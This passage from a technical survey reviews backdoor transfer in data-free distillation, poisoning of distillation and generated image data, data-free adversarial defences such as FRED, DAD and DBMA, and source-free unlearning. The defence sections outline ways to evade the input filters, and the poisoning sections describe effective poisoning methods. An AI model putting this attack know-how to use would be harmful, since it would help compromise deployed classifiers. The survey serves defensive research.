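| Faint pattern (L₂ invisible) | 93.9 / 100.0 | 77.2 / 1.2 | 82.0 / 0.3 | 70.7 / 1.9 |
| Stripes | 90.5 / 97.3 | 77.4 / 0.0 | 77.9 / 0.0 | 72.2 / 0.0 |

Hong and colleagues suggest that triggers spread over the whole image are less likely to transfer. The stripes and the faint pattern fit this explanation, but the watermark and Blend are also spread out and transferred strongly. The results also depend on the dataset and the networks. On traffic signs, every backdoor they tested passed through ZSKT. On CIFAR-10, the grid backdoor reached only 4.6% when the teacher had 40 layers instead of 16.

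ZSKT and CMI search for images on which the teacher and student disagree, and a trigger is an effective way to make them disagree. Suppose that, with only two classes, the teacher gives an ordinary cat picture a probability of 0.9 for cat and the student gives it 0.8. The KL divergence is then about 0.04. Adding the trigger lowers the teacher's probability for cat to 0.01, while a student without the backdoor still gives 0.8, so the divergence rises to about 1.5. A search for disagreement can therefore lead towards the trigger, although this example does not prove that the search reaches it.

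The direct evidence is mixed. Some of the synthetic images behaved like triggered ones in a test that ABD uses, described below. In a second test, Hong and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell triggered from clean images using only the teacher's outputs, then applied it to the synthetic images. They could not explain from the results why only some backdoors transferred. CMI's images are more realistic than ZSKT's but still passed on the watermark backdoor at a rate of 99.0%.

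The patches of a single photograph are a better test of whether the teacher's labels pass the backdoor on, because the teacher has no part in making the patches and nobody has added a trigger to them. The student still learned the watermark backdoor at 100% and the grid backdoor at 99.6%, so the backdoor must have come through the teacher's outputs.

Hong and colleagues think that some unfamiliar images activate the same neurons as the trigger. Results from their output classifier support this for the patches, although they compare only two backdoors. The classifier labeled three to four times as many patches triggered when the teacher had the watermark backdoor, which always transferred, as when it had the L₀-invisible backdoor, which did not. The watermark also looks somewhat like random noise, so cropping and blending a photograph may accidentally produce a similar pattern. Pang and colleagues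 suspected the same of internet photographs. In such cases the input slightly resembles the trigger, and the student learns the rest of the backdoor from the teacher's output.

### Shuffling channels and checking the student

ABD has one step for the inputs and one for what the student has already learned. The first, called the shuffling vaccine, makes a copy of the teacher and randomly reorders the channels in its last five convolutional layers. An ordinary image activates many of these channels, and its class depends on their combination, which shuffling destroys. A trigger strongly activates only a few channels, so its effect often survives. An image is therefore suspicious if the teacher T and the shuffled copy T̃ give it similar outputs. The score is

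$$s(x)=\log D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\tilde T(x)\,\|\,T(x)\big)$$

and a low score means that the image may act as a trigger. In one test, a randomly chosen triggered image scored lower than a randomly chosen clean one 98.4% of the time.

With ZSKT or CMI, ABD flags images as suspicious when the teacher and the three shuffled copies predict the same class. It then rewards the generator for making their outputs differ, which moves the search away from such images. With existing images, such as patches of a photograph, ABD gives the suspicious ones less weight in training.

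Some shuffles don't work, and the repairer has no known triggers to test them with. ABD therefore scores a batch of synthetic images and accepts a shuffle only if at least 2% of the scores are more than three standard deviations below the mean. In a normal distribution, far fewer than 1% would be that low. About 22% of shuffles passed in the researchers' tests, and ABD tries up to eight. At that rate, all eight would fail about 14% of the time.

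The second step, self-retrospection, comes near the end of distillation. It searches for one pattern δ that changes the student's outputs on many images, and trains the student to ignore it:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(S(x_i|\theta)\,\|\,S(x_i+\delta|\theta)\big)$$

This is I-BAU's scheme applied to the student, S. It compares the student's outputs with and without the pattern, so it needs no labels.

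In the table, ABD lowers the average attack success rate of ZSKT students from 48.3% to 10.3%, compared with 5.5% for clean images. It also lowers average accuracy by about six points, sometimes without any benefit. The L₂-invisible backdoor did not transfer even without ABD, but ABD still reduced the student's accuracy from 82.0% to 70.7%. A repairer who doesn't know whether a backdoor will transfer has to accept this risk.

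ABD also worked with the other two methods, though it reduced accuracy by different amounts. With CMI, the watermark's success rate fell from 99.0% to 8.0% and accuracy from 89.1% to 79.8%. With patches of a photograph, the success rate fell from 100% to 21.8%, but accuracy fell by 20 points, to 62.3%.

Shuffling works better against the grid trigger and self-retrospection against the watermark. To test the two steps separately, Hong and colleagues turned off the check on shuffles. Shuffling alone reduced the grid backdoor's success rate from 87.8% to 0.3%, whereas self-retrospection alone reduced it only to 76.2%. For the watermark, the rate was 57.0% with shuffling, 44.1% with self-retrospection and 22.5% with both. Hong and colleagues say self-retrospection does poorly on the grid because the grid trigger is not the strongest pattern the search can find. FRED's stability terms address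 the same problem.

### How far the two results fit together

Chen and colleagues found no triggers in reconstructed images, but Hong and colleagues found that data-free distillation often transfers the backdoor. These results are compatible because the methods differ in both inputs and labels.

FRED searches for images using a generator that was trained on clean public images and stays fixed during the search. The backdoored network can therefore influence which images the search selects, but not which ones the generator can produce. ZSKT and CMI train their generators from scratch using signals from the teacher and student, so their images can differ much more from real ones. FRED also rewards images whose outputs stay the same when a pattern is added, whereas ZSKT rewards images on which the teacher and student disagree.

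The difference in labels may matter more. When FRED reconstructs a stop sign, the repairer labels it a stop sign, whatever the backdoored network outputs. In distillation, the label is the teacher's full set of probabilities. The photograph patches contained no added triggers, but the student still learned backdoors from them, so an image set can pass a trigger detector and still be unsafe for distillation. Training a student on FRED's images with a backdoored teacher's outputs as labels would show how much of FRED's safety comes from the images and how much from the labels, but neither paper did this.

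### Backdoors that survive clean images

Clean images from the original data do not stop every backdoor, although they were the safe option in Hong and colleagues' experiment. In *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) distilled ImageNet teachers on clean images. For four conventional backdoors, including BadNets, Blend and WaNet, the attack success rate dropped from between 96% and 100% in the teacher to below 1% in the student. For backdoors tied to patterns already common in ordinary pictures, the student's rate was still between 94.8% and 99.0%.

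The difference comes from the teacher's labels. Some clean images happen to contain the pattern, and the teacher assigns them to the attacker's class, so the student can learn the rule from unaltered images. Conventional triggers rarely occur in clean data.

Changing the source of the images did not reliably help. The backdoors succeeded 100% of the time when the student trained on everyday photographs from MS COCO, and at least 94.8% of the time when it trained on computer-rendered images, although those students were only about 15% accurate on clean images. When Lee and colleagues used 50 ImageNet classes, the backdoors' success rate was at least 94.7% if the attacker's class was among them and 0% if it was not. But a student that never trains on a class may never predict it, so leaving out the attacker's class is unlikely to give a usable repair.

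Correct labels could in principle counteract the teacher's wrong ones. Lee and colleagues trained their students on both, with a weight of 0.7 on the teacher's outputs. Reducing this weight to 0.5 lowered the success rate of one kind of backdoor from 94.8% to 52.5%, but the other kind's only from 99.0% to 94.8%. CLP, the pruning method that needs no images, removed the first kind completely but left the second with a success rate of at least 97%.

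These backdoors are also a problem for the equilibrium argument. A pattern that is common in clean images is part of the real data, so a good generator should reproduce it. Lee and colleagues did not test reconstructed images, so it is unknown whether FRED's search would favour such patterns.

### Poison from outside the network

Borrowed and generated data can also contain a backdoor that did not come from the network being repaired. In *How to Backdoor Image Knowledge Distillation*, Ma, Mitra and colleagues (2025) used teachers without a backdoor and poisoned only the images used for distillation. Ordinary poisoned images had little effect when the student learned only from the teacher's outputs, because a clean teacher still outputs the right class when the trigger is present. But images that the clean teacher misclassified did plant a backdoor in the student.

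On CIFAR-10, six of the eleven kinds of manipulated image that Ma and colleagues tried gave an attack success rate above 90%, compared with 3% to 4% after distillation on clean images. Accuracy on clean images barely changed. Poisoning a tenth of the images in one class, or about 1% of the whole set, was enough for a success rate of about 75%. In tests of student size, the success rate stayed at 99% or more even for a student with about a quarter of the largest one's weights. All the CIFAR-10 tests used a trigger meant to make the model classify deer as frogs, so the rates may differ for other pairs of classes.

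A repairer who uses unlabelled images from elsewhere therefore can't rely on the network's labels to filter out poisoned ones, even if the network has no backdoor of its own. In the worst case, the repair could remove one backdoor and add another.

Generated images can also be poisoned while they are being made. Xiang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation*, studied small datasets that had been expanded by an image generator. Five of the six existing attacks they tried were less successful on average with generated images than with natural ones. The average success rate of COMBAT, one of the stronger attacks, was 22.7% with natural images and 7.9% with generated ones. They also found that when both kinds of image carry a trigger, a classifier without a backdoor recognises the generated ones more confidently. A network trained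 on generated images can therefore rely less on the trigger.

However, an attack designed for generated images succeeded an average of 71.7% of the time across six datasets, with almost no loss of accuracy. On CIFAR-10 images it succeeded 98.3% of the time. Here the attacker controls the generation process, whereas Chen and colleagues poisoned only the generator's training data. A generator that is safe when its training data are poisoned can therefore still be unsafe if an attacker controls it.

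Inspecting the generated images may not reveal the poisoning. When Xiang and colleagues asked 20 people to find the one poisoned image in each group of five, the participants did no better than chance. Using a diffusion model to remove triggers helped somewhat, but the attack still succeeded 51% to 82% of the time on the three datasets tested.

In federated learning, poisoned synthetic data can spread a backdoor to many networks at once. Several organisations, or clients, each train a network on private data, and a central server combines the results. In some systems, the server does this with images from a large generative model. Bi and Li (2024), in *Securing Federated Learning against Backdoor Threats with Foundation Model Integration*, explain that if those images contain a backdoor, the combined network can learn it, and the server then sends that network to every client. The usual defences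 flag clients whose updates differ from the rest, but here the clients' data are clean and no update stands out.

The server has no real images, so Bi and Li's defence has to use the same synthetic set, which may be poisoned. It relies on the observation that triggers tend to cause unusually large activations inside a network, and it sets an upper limit z_l on the activations in certain layers. It chooses the limits by minimising

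$$\sum_{x,c}\big[\bar G_c(x)-G_c(x)\big]^2+\lambda\sum_l\|z_l\|_2$$

where G_c(x) is the original network's score for class c and Ḡ_c(x) is the score with the limits in place. The first term keeps the network's behaviour on the synthetic images unchanged, and the second makes the limits as tight as possible.

Bi and Li match the original scores instead of the labels because poisoned images may have wrong labels, but those scores come from a network that may already have the backdoor. If a synthetic image contains the trigger, the first term favours keeping the network's response to it, and only tightening the limits counteracts the backdoor.

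## Hardening a network against adversarial examples without its data

A network without a backdoor can still misclassify adversarial examples. Adversarial training counters this by training the network on such examples with their correct labels. Unlike backdoor removal, it gives each example its own perturbation:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty\le\epsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta_i),\,y_i\big)$$

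The norm ‖δ‖∞ is the largest change to any single value in the image, and the usual limit is ε = 8/255. Image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so the attacker may change every value by up to eight steps, about 3% of the range. People hardly notice such changes, but their effects on the network can add up. Suppose a linear classifier has 3,072 weights, one for each value in a CIFAR-10 image, and each weight is 0.01 or −0.01. An attacker who moves every value by 8/255 in the harmful direction changes the score by 3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255, or about 0.96. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out, typically moving the score by about 0.02.

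For a deep network, nobody can solve the inner maximisation exactly. Projected gradient descent (PGD) approximates it, and also serves as an attack:

$$x^{k+1}=\Pi_\epsilon\Big(x^k+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f_\theta(x^k),y)\big)\Big)$$

Each step moves every value by α in the direction that raises the loss. The projection Π then moves any value that is further than ε from the original back to that limit. With α = 2/255, four steps in the same direction reach the limit of ε = 8/255.

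Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the network still classifies correctly under attack. PGD can overstate it, because its search sometimes misses an adversarial example. AutoAttack is a stricter test. It combines several attacks that need no manual tuning, and counts an image as correct only if all of them fail.

### Why the substitute images matter more here

A few examples, even poor ones, can be enough to find a backdoor's trigger, because the trigger is a single pattern. Hardening, however, requires every ordinary input to be far enough from the boundary between classes. The network learns this distance from its examples, so they must resemble the real inputs.

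The two-weight classifier from earlier sections shows how adversarial training on inverted examples can fail to protect real ones. Its weights are w = (1, 0), a real example lies at (2, 3), and model inversion has produced (5, 0.5). Suppose an attacker can change each coordinate by up to 2.5. The attacker can move the real example to (−0.5, 3), which the classifier gets wrong. The same attack moves the inverted example to (2.5, 0.5), which the classifier still gets right with 92% confidence. One training step on this attacked inverted example, at a learning rate of 1, changes the weights only to (1.19, 0.04), and the attack on (2, 3) still succeeds. The same step on the attacked real example changes the weights to (0.69, 1.87), after which no permitted change to (2, 3) can alter its class.

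Robustness is hard to achieve even with real data. *DAD++* (Nayak, Khatri and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier work showing that a network needs substantially more training data for good robust accuracy than for good clean accuracy.

### Adversarial fine-tuning on FRED's images

Chen and colleagues used images from FRED, their stabilised search through a generator, for adversarial fine-tuning. Adversarial fine-tuning is a shorter form of adversarial training that starts from a finished network. They compared FRED's images with the same number of real training images and with the other substitute sets from their backdoor experiments. Each table cell gives, in percent, clean accuracy, then accuracy under PGD and under AutoAttack, both at 8/255.

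| Images used for fine-tuning | Traffic signs | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93.8 / 9.0 / 10.0 | 92.2 / 5.2 / 7.3 |
| Real images | 91.4 / 16.2 / 15.4 | 85.4 / 42.3 / 23.8 |
| Out-of-distribution images | 32.3 / 9.2 / 8.1 | 45.3 / 13.1 / 12.0 |
| Pixel inversion | 91.2 / 10.1 / 10.2 | 90.1 / 6.0 / 7.2 |
| GMI | 91.5 / 19.2 / 15.3 | 90.3 / 21.2 / 14.4 |
| FRED | 91.9 / 22.8 / 21.7 | 90.5 / 23.6 / 14.9 |

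On traffic signs, FRED's images worked better than real ones. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the data-perturbation loss, which makes the images resistant to small perturbations. The attack then has to search for larger perturbations during fine-tuning, and the network learns to withstand those.

On CIFAR-10, by contrast, real images worked better than FRED's. They raised accuracy under AutoAttack to 23.8%, nine points higher than FRED's images did, and the gap under PGD was almost 19 points. FRED's extra loss terms added little on this dataset, since plain GMI images did nearly as well. Real images lowered clean accuracy by about seven points and FRED's by less than two, so fine-tuning with FRED's images may have changed the network less.

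Pixel-inverted images left robust accuracy almost unchanged on both datasets, as the two-weight example would suggest. The out-of-distribution images eliminated most of the clean accuracy, and on traffic signs they did not improve accuracy under AutoAttack.

All of these figures are low. Even the best traffic-sign network misclassified nearly four in five signs under AutoAttack. When Chen and colleagues raised the perturbation limit to 10/255, its accuracy fell to 14.6%, and under PGD at 16/255 it was 4.1%. They left out their face classifier because fine-tuning it on the full original dataset made it only slightly more robust.

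The true figures may be even lower. Before fine-tuning, both networks did slightly better under AutoAttack than under PGD, although AutoAttack should be the harder test. Chen and colleagues reply that an undefended network is so easy to fool that AutoAttack has no advantage. But they measured 7.3% accuracy under AutoAttack, while Nayak, Rawal and Chakraborty (2022), in *DAD*, measured 0% for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network of the same design, ResNet-18, at the same limit. The two networks came from different training runs, but the gap suggests that the attack in the FRED experiments was weaker than it could have been.

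Chen and colleagues adjusted the published learning-rate schedule for this kind of fine-tuning because they found it did not suit their images. Someone repairing a network without labelled test images could not tell which schedule works.

### Copying robustness from a robust teacher

Another way to get a robust network without data is to distil it from a large network that is already robust. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023) call this data-free adversarial robustness distillation (DFARD) in *Out of Thin Air*. They aim to put a robust network on a small device when the original data are private. DFARD does not repair a vulnerable network, and it could help a repairer only if a robust network for the same task already existed.

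DFARD alternately trains a generator and a student. The generator produces images that the teacher assigns to a chosen class but for which the student's outputs differ from the teacher's. Projected gradient descent (PGD) then turns these images into adversarial examples, and the student learns to match the teacher's outputs on them. If the teacher were vulnerable to adversarial examples, it could misclassify the altered images, and the student would copy its mistakes.

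Wang and colleagues add two automatic adjustments. The first sets the distillation temperature from the difference between the teacher's confidence and the student's, averaged over a batch:

$$\tilde\tau=\max\big(C\cdot\overline{|\mathrm{Con}_t-\mathrm{Con}_s|},\;1\big)$$

Here C is the number of classes, and both confidences are for the teacher's top class. With ten classes, an average difference of 0.4 gives a temperature of 4, which makes the outputs easier to match. Once the difference falls to 0.1 or less, the temperature stays at 1.

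The second adjustment concerns the generator's loss. One part rewards images that the teacher classifies confidently, and the other rewards disagreement between teacher and student. The first part gets a weight of

$$\lambda=\frac{1}{C\cdot\overline{\mathrm{Con}_t}}$$

and the second gets 1 − λ. With ten classes and an average teacher confidence of 0.5, λ is 0.2. If confidence rises to 0.9, λ falls to 0.11. Wang and colleagues argue that when a teacher is almost certain of one class, its outputs contain little information about the others, so there is less for the student to learn.

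On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 student reached 66.4% clean accuracy and 32.1% under AutoAttack at 8/255. On CIFAR-100, the figures were 46.3% and 19.2%. Most of the gain on CIFAR-10 came from the adjustable weight. Accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 24.0% to 29.9% with the adjustable weight alone, and to 26.2% with the adjustable temperature alone.

The same experiment shows that images that work well for copying a teacher's accuracy do not always work well for copying its robustness. CMI, which gave the most accurate students in ordinary distillation, did worst of the nine methods tested on CIFAR-10. Its ResNet-18 student reached 20.4% under AutoAttack, while ZSKT's reached 26.7% and DeepInversion's 27.9%. Wang and colleagues think that CMI and DeepInversion focus too much on imitating the original data and neglect the information in the teacher's outputs. This explanation fits CMI better than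 DeepInversion, which ranked second on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, CMI came close to the best of the older methods.

These figures are somewhat optimistic for all nine methods. Wang and colleagues reported each student from the point in its training when it did best against a PGD attack, and finding that point requires labelled images.

### Filtering the inputs

A defender can also leave the network's weights unchanged and clean inputs before the network receives them. Nayak, Rawal and Chakraborty's method, DAD (Data-free Adversarial Defense), checks whether each image is adversarial and filters those it flags.

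The detector is a small network that receives the classifier's logits. DAD first trains it on an unrelated labelled dataset, using a classifier for that dataset and adversarial examples made against that classifier. To adapt the detector to the network it will protect, DAD uses unlabelled test images and adversarial versions of them. It adjusts the detector to give confident answers, use both answers about equally often, and give similar images the same answer. DAD is "data-free" in that it needs none of the training data, though it does need unlabelled images of the kind the network will receive. The experiments tested the detector on the same images and attack it had adapted to, which makes its task easier than in practice.

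The filter relies on the observation that adversarial perturbations mostly affect an image's high frequencies, the fine detail that changes from pixel to pixel. A Fourier transform separates the frequencies, and the filter keeps only those within a radius r. A small radius removes more of the attack but also more of the picture. DAD therefore chooses r separately for each image, from 2 to 16 in steps of 2, by comparing two scores:

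- The first measures how similar the filtered image is to the unfiltered one, on a scale from 0 to 1.
- The second is the share of ten predictions on the filtered image that match the original prediction. The ten can differ because dropout switches off random parts of the network each time.

If the image is adversarial, a prediction that doesn't change after filtering suggests that the perturbation has survived the filter. DAD increases the radius as long as the similarity score is higher than the fraction of predictions that match. For example, if the similarity is 0.7 at radius 6 and 0.8 at radius 8, and the fraction of matching predictions rises from 0.6 to 1.0, DAD stops at radius 6.

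For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the detector recognised 91.4% of images attacked with AutoAttack and wrongly flagged 0.04% of clean ones. With a perfect detector, filtering would have given 40.3% accuracy on the attacked images, compared with 24.8% for a randomly chosen radius. The complete defence raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 0% to 37.37%, while clean accuracy fell from 93.07% to 93.05%.

False alarms can be expensive, because the filter looks for a radius at which the prediction changes. This helps when the original prediction was wrong, but for a clean image it tends to replace a right answer with a wrong one. DAD++ reduces the problem by making the filter depend on the detector's confidence. If r′ is the radius chosen as before, w is the width of the image, and p is the estimated probability that the image is clean, the new radius is

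$$r^*=\max(r',\,w\,p)$$

If the detector considers a 32-pixel image 90% likely to be clean, the radius is at least 28.8, which leaves the image almost unchanged. At 10%, the minimum is 3.2. The change helped most on CUB, a collection of bird photographs, where the undefended network had a clean accuracy of 75.3%. In a test with PGD, DAD lowered clean accuracy to 63.1% and DAD++ lowered it to 71.0%. Accuracy on the attacked images was 30.6% for DAD and 28.9% for DAD++.

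### Attackers who know about the filter

In the main experiments on DAD and DAD++, the attacker computes each perturbation against the undefended network, ignoring the detector and filter. The 37.37% accuracy was therefore measured against an attacker who does not know about the defence.

An attacker who knew how the defence works could restrict the perturbation to low frequencies. The Fourier filter is linear, so at a given radius, filtering a perturbed image gives the filtered image plus the filtered perturbation, and a perturbation made only of low frequencies within that radius passes through unchanged. Because the detector is an ordinary network, an attacker with access to its weights could also use gradients to find images that it classifies as clean. These attacks might not always defeat the defence, but the reported tests do not include them.

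Robustness scores for adversarial training and for filters that need no training data are not directly comparable, because the attacks differ. An attack on an adversarially trained network normally targets the hardened network itself, while these filters only have to remove perturbations designed for a network without them. *DAD++* reports results for both kinds of defence on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-50 under PGD. Adversarial training reached 46.1%, DAD++ 48.5%, and another filtering method, DIDIP, 83.1%. DIDIP reconstructs every image by fitting a new network to it, which took 38 minutes for 200 images. In *DAD*, Nayak and colleagues themselves describe adversarial training as arguably the only defence that has stood the test of time.

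In *Data-free Defense of Black Box Models Against Adversarial Attacks*, Nayak, Khatri and colleagues (2022) tested a related defence, DBMA, under more demanding conditions, where even the defender can only query the classifier and has neither its weights nor its training data. The defender trains a generator on other data to produce images that the classifier labels confidently, then trains a surrogate network to copy the classifier's outputs on those images. The surrogate provides the gradients needed to build an input cleaner.

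The first part of the cleaner uses a wavelet transform, which splits an image into a coarse version and a set of details. In the simplest kind, two neighbouring values of 100 and 104 become an average of 102 and a half-difference of −2. If an attack changes the values to 108 and 96, the average is still 102 but the half-difference becomes 6, so the whole perturbation is in the detail. DBMA keeps the coarse part and only the largest details. On CIFAR-10, it kept the largest 16% of the details. It chose this share by measuring how often the classifier's predictions on synthetic images stayed the same after filtering.

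The second part, the regenerator, is a network that restores some of the lost detail. It is trained on synthetic images with three aims: the surrogate should respond to a restored clean image as it did to the original, the restored clean and attacked versions should get the same prediction, and both restored versions should look like the original.

The attacker in DBMA's tests copies the entire defended system, including the cleaner, with the same method the defender used to copy the classifier. The attacker then makes adversarial examples against this copy and tries them on the real system. The table gives results in percent for an AlexNet classifier on CIFAR-10 when the attacker's copy is also an AlexNet.

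| Defence | Clean accuracy | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.6 | 2.2 | 8.6 |
| Wavelet filter only | 77.9 | 14.0 | 21.3 |
| Filter and regenerator (DBMA) | 73.8 | 31.7 | 40.6 |

The improvement is large, but clean accuracy falls by almost nine points. Against a weaker copy, a half-sized AlexNet, DBMA reached 50.6% under AutoAttack. PGD was more successful than AutoAttack in both cases, so the AutoAttack figures that Nayak and colleagues emphasise are not the worst case. AutoAttack is usually stronger when it can use the target network's gradients, but here both attacks can use only the copy's, and an example that fools the copy may not fool the original.

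This attacker accounts for the defence only as far as the copy reproduces it. An attacker could instead estimate gradients by querying the defended system directly, which avoids the errors of an imperfect copy. The main experiments do not include such an attack. The wavelet example also suggests that an attacker could get round the filter by adding 8 to both neighbouring values, which changes their average but not the detail.

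### Comparison with methods that use the original data

Several of these papers report AutoAttack results at 8/255 for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, so the results are comparable. The last row gives the range for five methods that Nayak and colleagues list in *DAD*, all of which train on the original data. Accuracy is in percent.

| Method | Starting network | What the attack targets | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack |
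|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on FRED's images | vulnerable | the repaired network | 90.5 | 14.9 |
| DFARD | robust teacher | the student | 66.4 | 32.1 |
| DAD | vulnerable | the network without its filter | 93.1 | 37.4 |
| Training with original data, 2019–2021 | none required | the trained network | 81.3–87.3 | 38.5–54.4 |

Nayak and colleagues call DAD's result quite competitive with those of methods that use the original training data. It is only about one point below the lowest of those results and has a higher clean accuracy, but DAD was tested against weaker attacks. Those methods also date from 2019 to 2021, so DAD would probably compare less favourably with newer ones.

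Only the first row gives results for attacks on a vulnerable network whose weights had been changed without its data. Its accuracy of 14.9% is less than half that of the weakest method with data. The small substitute set explains part of the gap, because fine-tuning on equally few real images reached only 23.8%.

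## Removing learned data when the rest of the training set is gone

Unlearning removes the influence of some training data, the forget set D_f, and keeps that of the rest, the retain set D_r. Ideally, the result behaves like a network trained from scratch on D_r alone. Retraining is slow, and impossible without D_r, so most methods adjust the existing weights instead. Song, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Forgetting without Access*, write the task as a loss with two terms:

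$$\min_\theta\;-\lambda\,L(D_f;\theta)+(1-\lambda)\,L(D_r;\theta)$$

Here L is the mean loss over a set, and λ lies between 0 and 1. The forgetting term rewards errors on the forget set, and the retention term penalises errors on the retain set.

To see how the terms interact, suppose a model has a single weight, w, and predicts w for every example. The training values are 1, 1 and 4, and the loss on a value y is ½(w − y)². Training sets w to the average of the values, which is 2. If the owner of the 4 wants it removed, retraining without it gives w = 1. The formula with λ = 0.2 gives w = 0, which overshoots because the forgetting term pushes w away from 4, whereas retraining only leaves the 4 out of the average.

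If the retain set is missing, only the forgetting term is left. Gradient descent then pushes w down past 1 and never stops, because the error on the 4 can grow without limit. In a real network, this causes drawdown. In *Towards Source-Free Machine Unlearning*, Ahmed, Basaran and colleagues (2025) removed a random tenth of the training data from a CIFAR-10 classifier. Retraining gave 72% test accuracy. Raising the loss on the forget set alone gave 51.9%, and fine-tuning on the forget set with random wrong labels gave 20.6%.

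If the forget set is missing, only the retention term is left. The one-weight model would still reach w = 1, but a deep network usually fits its retained examples already, so their gradient is close to zero and gives the network almost no signal to forget. When Song and colleagues fine-tuned a CIFAR-10 network on a tenth of the retained data at a low learning rate, it still recognised 38.7% of the images in the forgotten class. A learning rate ten times as high reduced this to 5.7%, but accuracy on the other classes fell to 65.0%.

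If both sets are missing, the repairer has only the network and the name of a class to remove.

### Estimating the curvature of the missing data

The method of Ahmed and colleagues needs the forget set but not the retain set. They call this setting source-free unlearning. For a linear classifier with trained weights w*, they start from a known update:

$$w_u=w^*+H_r^{-1}\nabla_f$$

Here ∇_f is the gradient of the summed loss on the forget set, and H_r is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which measures the curvature of the summed loss on the retain set. At the end of training the two sets' gradients cancel, so the retain gradient is −∇_f, and dividing by the curvature gives the distance to the retain set's minimum. In the one-weight model, ∇_f is 2 − 4 = −2 and the two retained examples have a total curvature of 2, so the update gives 2 − 1 = 1, the retrained value. The full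 method also adds a little random noise to hide any remaining trace of the data.

Computing H_r normally requires the retain set. To estimate it, Ahmed and colleagues change the weights by many small random amounts δ. Each change alters the retain loss by approximately

$$\delta L_r\approx\tfrac12\,\delta^\top H_r\,\delta-\nabla_f^\top\delta$$

If they knew δL_r for enough changes, they could solve for H_r. They can't compute it without the retain set, so they use the change in the forget loss, δL_f, and find the matrix X that fits best, allowing no negative curvature:

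$$\min_{X\succeq0}\;\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m\Big(\tfrac12\,\delta_i^\top X\,\delta_i-\nabla_f^\top\delta_i-\delta L_f(\delta_i)\Big)^2$$

The stated justification for the substitution is that both changes in loss approach zero as δ does. This makes both changes small, but not necessarily close relative to their size. δL_f contains the curvature of the forget set, H_f. If each random change is as likely as its opposite, the linear terms average out and the best-fitting X is H_f itself. In the one-weight model, this gives a curvature of 1 instead of 2, and the update lands on w = 0.

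Scaling the estimate up from one forgotten example to two retained ones would correct the error here, because every example has the same curvature. A random sample of a large training set should also have roughly the same average curvature as the rest, and Ahmed and colleagues chose their forget sets at random. One person's photographs, or a whole class, could have quite different curvature.

They also prove a bound on the gradient of the retain loss after the update. A gradient of zero would mean that the weights had reached the retrained solution. With n training examples, n_f of them forgotten, and d weights, the bound is

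$$\|\nabla L(w_u;D_r)\|_2\le\frac{4\gamma C^2n_f^2(n-n_f)}{\big[\rho(n-n_f)-\frac{2\epsilon}{2+d}\big]^2}$$

C limits the gradient of a single example, γ limits how fast the second derivative changes, and ρ is the strength of a penalty on large weights during training. ε is the largest difference between δL_r and δL_f, so calculating it requires the retain set. The proof also requires ρ(n − n_f) to be larger than 2ε/(2 + d), so it does not apply to models trained without the penalty.

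In the experiments, a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet supplied the features for a linear classifier. After 5% of the CIFAR-10 training data was removed, the classifier had 73% test accuracy, the same as the retrained one. At 10% it reached 70%, against 72% for retraining, and at 15% it reached 59%, against 73%. The 10% test used no weight penalty, so the bound does not apply to it. The estimate needs many random changes, and accuracy in the 10% test was only 57% with 250 changes instead of 500. The method can handle part of a deep network if the repairer replaces the last layers with a linear approximation. When this was done to a ResNet-18 and 10% of the CIFAR-100 data was removed, test accuracy was 62.8%, compared with 63.7% after retraining.

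### Sampling the retain set from saved statistics

Someone who expects deletion requests can prepare for them while the training data still exist. *DISCERN* (Segura-Kunsagi, Suárez-Díaz and colleagues, 2026) divides a network into a backbone, which turns an image into a list of features, and a final classifier, which turns the features into class scores. It runs the training images of each class through the backbone, fits a probability distribution to the resulting features, and saves only the distribution's parameters. When a deletion request arrives, it samples 1,000 feature vectors from the saved distributions of the classes to keep and feeds them, with their class labels, straight into the classifier. These vectors replace the retain set, but the forget set still consists of real images.

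For each forgotten image with true class y and scores z, the forgetting loss is

$$L_f=\max\big(0,\;z_y-\max_{j\ne y}z_j+m\big)$$

with a margin m of 10. If the true class scores 8 and the next best scores 5, the loss is 13. It reaches zero once the true class scores at least 10 less than the best alternative.

A single bell-shaped distribution doesn't fit every network's features. In the two vision transformers that Segura-Kunsagi and colleagues tested, the features of each class lay close to a sphere and clustered around one direction. For each class, DISCERN therefore chooses among five families of distributions, two of which describe directions on a sphere.

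This preparation brought no clear advantage for removing one class. On CIFAR-10 with the transformer ViT-B/16, DISCERN reduced accuracy on the forgotten class to zero and kept 91.3% accuracy on the other classes. DELETE, a distillation method that needs neither the retain set nor saved statistics, also reduced accuracy on the forgotten class to zero, and it kept 95.9% on the others.

The difference appeared when deletion requests came one after another. Each cell in the table gives the percent accuracy on the retained classes, then on the forgotten ones, after removing 20 CIFAR-100 classes one at a time. DISCERN uses a different forgetting loss here, which makes the network spread its predicted probability for a forgotten image across the remaining classes.

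| Network | Retraining | DISCERN | DELETE |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 (transformer) | 86.3 / 0.0 | 78.3 / 18.2 | 2.5 / 0.1 |
| Swin-T (transformer) | 86.8 / 0.0 | 75.1 / 0.1 | 11.8 / 0.0 |
| ResNet-18 (convolutional) | 81.8 / 0.0 | 26.9 / 0.1 | 18.6 / 9.6 |
| EfficientNetV2-S (convolutional) | 86.5 / 0.0 | 1.0 / 1.0 | 3.7 / 0.6 |

When DELETE removed the same 20 classes from ViT-B/16 all at once, it kept 84.8% accuracy on the rest, so the repeated updates must have caused the collapse. DISCERN largely avoided the collapse on the transformers, though ViT-B/16 regained some of the forgotten classes, and its accuracy on them rose from 2.7% after five deletions to 18.2% after twenty. DISCERN also failed on the convolutional networks. Its original forgetting loss did better on EfficientNetV2-S but still left only 41.8% accuracy on the retained classes.

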